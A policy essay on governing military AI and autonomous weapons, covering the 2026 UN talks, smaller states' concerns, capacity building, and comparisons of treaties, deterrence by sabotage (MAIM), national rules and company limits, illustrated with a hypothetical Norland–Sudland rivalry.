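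The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

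The parties to the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the compromise gives countries two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

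Both reactions are reasonable. The old mandate was about to end, and the parties have now agreed to keep working on possible rules. But they left open whether any rules will bind them, and the seven countries did not get the negotiations they wanted. Any party can still block the result in 2028. The extension may also slow the wider discussion of military AI, since governments that want to delay a new working group can again say they are waiting for these talks to finish.

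Even a successful agreement might not do much for stability. The five sections of the experts' draft at the end of 2025 covered what counts as an autonomous weapon, how the laws of war apply, prohibitions and limits, other steps to comply with those laws, and accountability. None was about escalation or communication between rivals. The General Assembly took a broader view in its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, quoted by Stop Killer Robots, where it warned of miscalculation, arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. It called for further talks but offered no measures against these dangers.

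A dispute over wording shows how the two aims differ. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most other states want to drop the word because it could exclude weapons that injure people or damage objects. If one of Norland's autonomous vessels sank an uncrewed vessel from Sudland, nobody would die, but Sudland might retaliate. An agreement limited to lethal weapons might not cover the type of encounter most likely to start a crisis at sea.

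The experts have explored a suggestion from the International Committee of the Red Cross to keep the word "lethal" but add that a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used without killing anyone. Israel and the United States gave this some initial support. The addition would be worth keeping for stability, even if delegates wanted it mainly to protect civilians.

Support for action remains high. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for the UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), up from 156 at the same stage in 2025. But a majority that large had existed for several years, and it did not stop a handful of countries from weakening the outcome in November.

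### Why smaller states take part

Few of the states in these talks will build advanced military AI, and most could not stop a war between great powers. UNIDIR's five regional consultations in 2025 help explain why they come anyway. Participants had different dangers in mind:

- Many African states worried most about armed groups acquiring the technology.
- States in West Asia and the Middle East were especially concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Some participants warned that, in South Asia, where there is little mutual trust, AI could speed up a conventional conflict until someone used a nuclear weapon.
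- Several Latin American participants noted that their region has no wars between states and that their armed forces mostly do other work, such as disaster relief. Some objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI.

Afina summarises what participants said and does not count how many governments held each view. Still, the differences suggest that many states would feel a single global text on escalation missed their main problem. They also support Guterres's idea of regional measures. For example, an agreement between India and Pakistan could cover drones near missile bases, and African neighbours could share warnings about armed groups.

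Many states said they lacked the money, experts and digital infrastructure to manage the risks, and they worried about depending on foreign suppliers. At the Geneva exchanges, India's ambassador called for fair access to AI for developing countries, according to NDTV. Many states also prefer the UN to gatherings outside it. A small country's vote at the UN counts as much as China's, while the hosts of a summit decide whom to invite.

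Argüello (2026) argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that helping these states is itself a way to prevent conflict. Most countries will buy or license military AI rather than develop it. Without their own experts, they may not know what they have bought, whether a supplier can change it remotely or what went wrong after an accident. She proposes training and shared tools for tasks such as checking suppliers, keeping records of software versions, investigating failures and retiring old systems safely.

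Suppose Norland bought its patrol drones from a company in a third country. One night the company sends an update that makes the drones turn towards a source of jamming instead of retreating. Norland's officers don't notice. The next day Sudland jams a drone, as it often does, and the drone flies straight at its ship. Sudland's captain assumes Norland has given its drones new orders. When Sudland complains, Norland honestly replies that nothing has changed, which sounds like a lie.

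A contract requiring the supplier to announce updates, and an officer able to test them, could have prevented the incident. With a record of software versions, Norland could at least have found the cause quickly and explained it. Argüello also wants states to name points of contact and agree on procedures for reporting serious incidents, because "the worst time to build communication channels is during a crisis."

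Her case rests on reasoning and on comparisons with nuclear safety, where countries that barely trust each other still share ways to track dangerous material. She offers no evidence that training has reduced military incidents, and for AI there is hardly any record to study. The argument is strongest for accidents and misunderstandings between countries that import their weapons, and weaker for a crisis between the United States and China, which already have plenty of experts.

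Training could also help a government fight more effectively, which might alarm its neighbours. Argüello partly addresses this concern by putting the ability to supervise systems before access to sensitive military capabilities. Donors could follow that order by funding testing centres and incident offices before helping anyone acquire drones.

### Do norms matter without the leading powers?

Sceptics can point out that the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but against the next one in 2025, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. Norms also give little protection against a government that has rejected them and is already at war. Years of diplomacy did not stop Russia from sending what were apparently fully autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia.

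The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines provides evidence for both sides. Canada and other mid-sized countries negotiated it outside the UN after talks under the same conventional weapons treaty, which required consensus, had produced only modest limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but in 2014 the United States pledged to follow most of the mine ban's rules outside the Korean peninsula, so a text written without a major power can still influence what that power does.

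The mine ban treaty's influence was not dependable. The United States loosened its policy on anti-personnel mines in 2020, tightened it in 2022 and gave such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. When the United Nations General Assembly voted that December on a resolution promoting the treaty, only Russia voted against it, but 19 countries abstained.

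For AI, supporters of norms can point to the 2022 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint repeated the pledge, and although China did not endorse the Blueprint, it accepted a narrower version of the pledge in Lima two months later. The Seoul summit may have made the idea more familiar, but three nuclear powers wrote the original pledge, and China made its commitment directly to the American president. The sequence shows that language can spread from one text to another, but not that smaller states persuaded China.

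The UN's work on cybersecurity offers the better precedent for crisis communication. In 2023, an open-ended working group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed by consensus to create a global directory of contacts. Regional organisations had already tried similar lists. Since May 2024, officials have been able to use the directory to find the right person in another government after a serious cyber incident. The officials listed are not obliged to answer, but the directory removes the delay of finding out whom to call.

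A working group on military AI could begin with the same task. Each government could simply name an office that is open around the clock, without having to define an autonomous weapon or reveal anything about its software. The United States and Russia might still refuse to take part, but other countries could start the directory and let them join later. It would immediately be useful to neighbours such as Norland and Sudland, and a later American administration could join by sending a telephone number.

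The major powers still have some ties to UN work on military AI. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, and its director said that all five long-established nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, had helped to fund it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) adds that the centre planned a forum for governments, companies and researchers, though the director was vague about what it would do. Funding research is much easier than accepting a rule, so the funding is weak evidence that these governments would sign anything. But the centre gives their experts a place to work on a contact list or a reporting format while their diplomats still argue about whether the UN should discuss military AI at all.

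## Would a ban, deterrence or unilateral restraint prevent conflict better?

Some critics of stability-first governance want to ban autonomous weapons outright. Others would rather deter rivals than negotiate with them, and a third group thinks each country should restrain itself without waiting for an agreement. The table compares these approaches with the measures in earlier sections.

| Approach | Causes of war it addresses | Would rivals accept it? | Would cheating show? | If it fails |
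|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-first measures | Misread actions, clashes between patrols | Probably, for notice and rules on encounters | Yes for distances, seldom for software | A rival may exploit a false promise |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Machines firing at machines, unpredictable weapons | Most states would, but not the United States or Russia | Mostly after use, from wreckage | States that obeyed may have weaker drones |
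| Technological lead | Deliberate attack by a weaker rival | They would try to catch up | No promise to break | An arms race or a pre-emptive attack |
| Threat of sabotage | A race for dominant AI | Only if they agreed what justified an attack | A hidden project might not | Attacks on data centres, possibly war |
| National rules | Accidents, too much trust in machines | No agreement needed | Seldom | Unsafe weapons enter service |
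| Company limits | Use of models that are not ready | No agreement needed | Sometimes, to the supplier | The armed forces change supplier |

### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use, and require that a person can intervene. Its main concern is that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, so it might mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

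Stop Killer Robots wants new international law to ensure human control over force. Supporters of a ban argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. They also want governments to act before autonomous weapons become too common to remove.

The United States opposes a ban. In a 2018 white paper, it argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If so, a ban would lead to more deaths, but Project Maven's record so far offers little support for that claim.

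A treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would help prevent some unwanted wars. It would bar Norland from sending out a patrol vessel whose behaviour its own officers could not predict, and limits on the area of operation might keep the vessel out of the disputed strait. But its ban on targeting people would not stop one uncrewed vessel from firing at another. Nor would it cover software that finds a rival's missile launchers for officers to attack, or AI agents that disable radar networks.

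The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is a precedent. States agreed to it before any army had used these weapons widely, and the United States, China and Russia all later joined. But armies gave up little by renouncing these lasers. They would probably give up more by renouncing autonomous drones, which can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio links and which Russia already appears to use.

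A ban on use would be easier to enforce than a ban on possession because investigators can examine wreckage, but they can do so only after the war has started. If Sudland loaded forbidden software on the first night, its drones would keep attacking despite jamming, while Norland's would turn back. Norland could reduce this risk by building radio links that are harder to jam, but it would still be at a disadvantage for a time.

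Supporters of a treaty also object that voluntary measures make harmful weapons acceptable. An incidents agreement for armed autonomous vessels would regulate the vessels rather than prohibit them, and a navy that followed it could call itself responsible. The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and still agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on their missiles in 1972. But the United States and Russia still have nuclear weapons, and safer management may have made them easier to keep.

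Waiting for a ban would leave today's vessels without any rules. Negotiators could instead conclude an incidents agreement now, with a clause stating that the agreement does not make any weapon lawful. The clause would preserve the case for a treaty, though a navy could still boast about its good conduct.

### People a security agreement can overlook

Human rights groups make a broader criticism. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, of Privacy International and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, object that the official debate in the UN's June 2026 exchanges concentrated on the laws of war. They say delegates treated data as a neutral technical input, even though it may include facial-recognition results or records of people's movements and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Human rights law applies when a government collects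 such data, whether or not a war follows.

Suppose Norland and Sudland agree to keep their surveillance drones 50 kilometres from the border. The agreement might prevent a war between them. But Norland could still send the drones over its own minority region, collect faces and phone records, and use them to compile a list of people to attack. Sudland would have no reason to complain, because none of this threatens it.

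Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It also calls for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. Companies would also stop supplying such systems. The moratorium would cover software like Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably miss, and would slow targeting decisions, whose speed can leave leaders with too little time. But armed forces already depend on such software, so the major powers are unlikely to accept a moratorium, and a rival could not easily verify compliance.

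Other parts of the critique are easier to put into practice. A government can require a legal basis for its military data, or put human rights conditions in contracts with suppliers, whatever its rivals do. Joris and colleagues also want military rules to build on civilian ones such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Neither covers national defence, so governments could borrow their principles but would need new law to apply them to armed forces.

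### Keeping the peace through a lead

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The best argument for such a lead is that governments seldom start wars they expect to lose. When two countries are closely matched, each may persuade itself that it would win.

A lead can also give a state time to be cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The leading state may be able to pause while it is still ahead, while the trailing state is tempted to neglect safety. The same could be true of drones, since a navy with the best ones can hold back a model that fails its tests without falling behind.

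CSIS expects that whichever country first builds software to coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power. The American nuclear advantage did not prevent conflicts with the Soviet Union and China, though it may have kept them smaller. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin during the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. In 1950 Chinese troops attacked American forces in Korea, although the United States had hundreds of nuclear weapons and China had none.

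A lead becomes dangerous when it threatens the rival's ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the gain that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *π* is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the attacker's loss from launching the strike. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. The attacker would have to gain more than 9,100 if the strike had a 10 per cent chance of success, but only about 122 if it had a 90 per cent chance.

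Better software for finding missile launchers raises *π*, and the rival would see the temptation to strike even if the leading country never intended to. A lead in defending against drones or repairing aircraft would be less alarming, though a rival might still fear it was part of preparations for an attack.

Superiority also does not prevent accidents, and the effort to stay ahead can cause them. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. That is a good reason to experiment in training and exercises that the United States controls, as CSIS proposes, but a much weaker reason to send unfinished systems into disputed waters.

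### Deterring a bid for dominance

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is meant to stop anyone from getting too far ahead in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The case for deterrence starts with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. If the rival controls the system, it might gain weapons that overwhelm everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the first state has a reason to stop the project. It could secretly degrade the model's training, openly attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. A government that expects this response should not try to build superintelligence.

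Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, but that keeping it stable will take care. They propose that governments communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. MAIM therefore relies on some of the same transparency as confidence-building measures. Its main advantage is that no state has to trust another's promise to stop.

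Iran's nuclear programme offers a partial test of whether sabotage can hold back a rival's programme without leading to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran continued to enrich uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Covert sabotage delayed the programme, but open force followed. Similar attacks between China and the United States would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation, which Iran had no weapons to threaten.

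*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because deterrence would then rest on threats to attack them with missiles. A country that feared sabotage would naturally harden its data centres, leaving its rivals with only missile attacks, the most violent option.

Rivals would also have trouble deciding when to act. Missiles in flight are evidence of a nuclear attack, but both sides have to estimate when an AI project becomes intolerable. A data centre may train a medical model one month and a cyber weapon the next. Sudland might act too late if it waited for proof that Norland was about to succeed, but acting on a suspicion might start a war over a medical model.

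*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly any mental task people can. Nuclear deterrence works because the victim can strike back. In this model, whoever reaches AGI first dominates its rival completely, so the threat of retaliation can't deter the leader. But the model assumes that success in developing AGI quickly leads to dominance in the physical world. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate until the winner found a way to disarm it, so it would have less reason to attack at the first sign of its rival's success.

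Other researchers are sceptical too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Sabotage during such a crisis could easily look like the start of a military campaign, especially if the damaged data centre also served the armed forces.

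Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses the race for dominance, which stability-first measures do little about. It does not help with malfunctions in individual systems, such as a faulty patrol boat. If MAIM fails, it can cause the kind of war that stability-first measures are meant to prevent.

### Rules a country sets for itself

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, shows what a country can do without an international agreement. It allows autonomous weapons, though many people think it bans them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This may mean that they decide where and why to use a weapon but don't approve each shot. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or request further instructions.

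As the Congressional Research Service explains, three senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the original directive did not say how to start a review, and the 2023 revision set out the steps.

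These rules reduce the risk of accidents, but they do not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed craft, which are among the systems most likely to frighten a rival. They would not have applied to the Norland cyber agent that disabled Sudland's radar data, or to Norland's surveillance flights over Sudland's missile roads.

Unilateral restraint can benefit the country that practises it. In his letter about the directive, Senator Gallego warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied troops or civilians. The host country might then withdraw permission for American bases or overflights. Testing against such manipulation protects the United States even if China and Russia do not do the same.

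But a government can change its own rules quickly. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon is also preparing for many more of these weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Chinese planners will probably give these plans more weight than a directive that may soon change.

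Congress could make the rules more durable. The Senate committee's draft defence act would write the existing review process into law and forbid AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But Liang notes that the draft lacks a ban, proposed in a separate bill, on AI targeting nuclear weapons. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it wants to expand the arsenal more safely rather than shrink it.

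China's stated policy may restrict less, though it sounds stricter. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it told the Geneva negotiators that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. If the prohibition covers only weapons that meet all five criteria, adding an off switch would exempt a weapon.

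### Limits set by AI companies

Some companies refuse to sell AI for certain military purposes. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Human Rights Watch took the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

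The strongest argument for developers limiting military use of their models is that they may know about mistakes a military customer has not found. They can also refuse immediately, whereas diplomats may need years to agree on a rule. The main objection is that elected governments should decide how to defend a country. CSIS wants the military to own the software that coordinates its autonomous weapons, partly to protect it from decisions by company executives.

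Trump's memorandum takes the government's side. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes as largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That weakens a company's ability to enforce its limits, but it helps stability. Under such a rule, the supplier in the earlier example would have had to tell Norland before sending the update that made Norland's drones turn towards jamming.

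Limits that companies set on military use of their technology have rarely lasted when armed forces wanted it enough. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Maven is now in wide use. Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. A company's refusal can delay a dangerous use and draw public attention to it, but cannot reassure a foreign rival for long.

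### Combining the approaches

National rules fit most easily with confidence-building measures. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must send Congress an annual report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify Congress of waivers. It could publish a short, unclassified version of the report. The United States would not need China's agreement to publish it, and China would learn which kinds of weapon had passed a review.

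A treaty could complement rules for encounters at sea. The Red Cross wants limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, and a navy would announce those same details before a patrol. The two negotiations can also move at different speeds. The United States and China could agree to keep their uncrewed vessels 2,000 metres apart while other countries are still debating a ban on weapons that target people.

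Rival states can seek a military lead and still communicate in a crisis, as the Cold War hotline showed, but seeking a lead conflicts with a treaty banning the weapons on which that lead depends. It also undermines efforts to reassure the other side about its nuclear forces if the lead comes from finding that side's launchers.

MAIM conflicts most sharply with the incident channel. A government may need hidden access to its rival's networks to threaten sabotage, but the channel works only if it can convince that rival that an intrusion was a mistake. If Sudland knew that Norland was ready to sabotage its data centres, Sudland's officers would have good reason to doubt a message blaming a malfunction. The two governments could promise to leave nuclear command networks alone whatever happened to their AI projects, but that would work only if each kept its command networks separate from the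 data centres its rival was threatening to attack.
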